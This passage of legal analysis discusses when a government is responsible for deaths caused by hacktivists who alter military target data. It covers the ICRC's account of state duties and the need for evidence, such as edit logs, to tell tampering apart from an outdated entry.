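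The hacktivist's government is responsible for the deaths if it instructed, directed or controlled the operation. If it only tolerated the group, the hacking isn't automatically attributable to it, but it may have breached its own duties. According to the ICRC, states must not encourage hackers to violate the law of war, must take feasible steps to prevent violations from their territory, and must prosecute war crimes and suppress other violations. A government that knew the group was altering targets and did nothing would have a much weaker defence than one that had no way of knowing.

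Any of these conclusions would depend on evidence that someone changed the symbol, such as an edit log. Without such evidence, investigators might mistake the hacktivist's crime for an outdated entry like the one at Minab.
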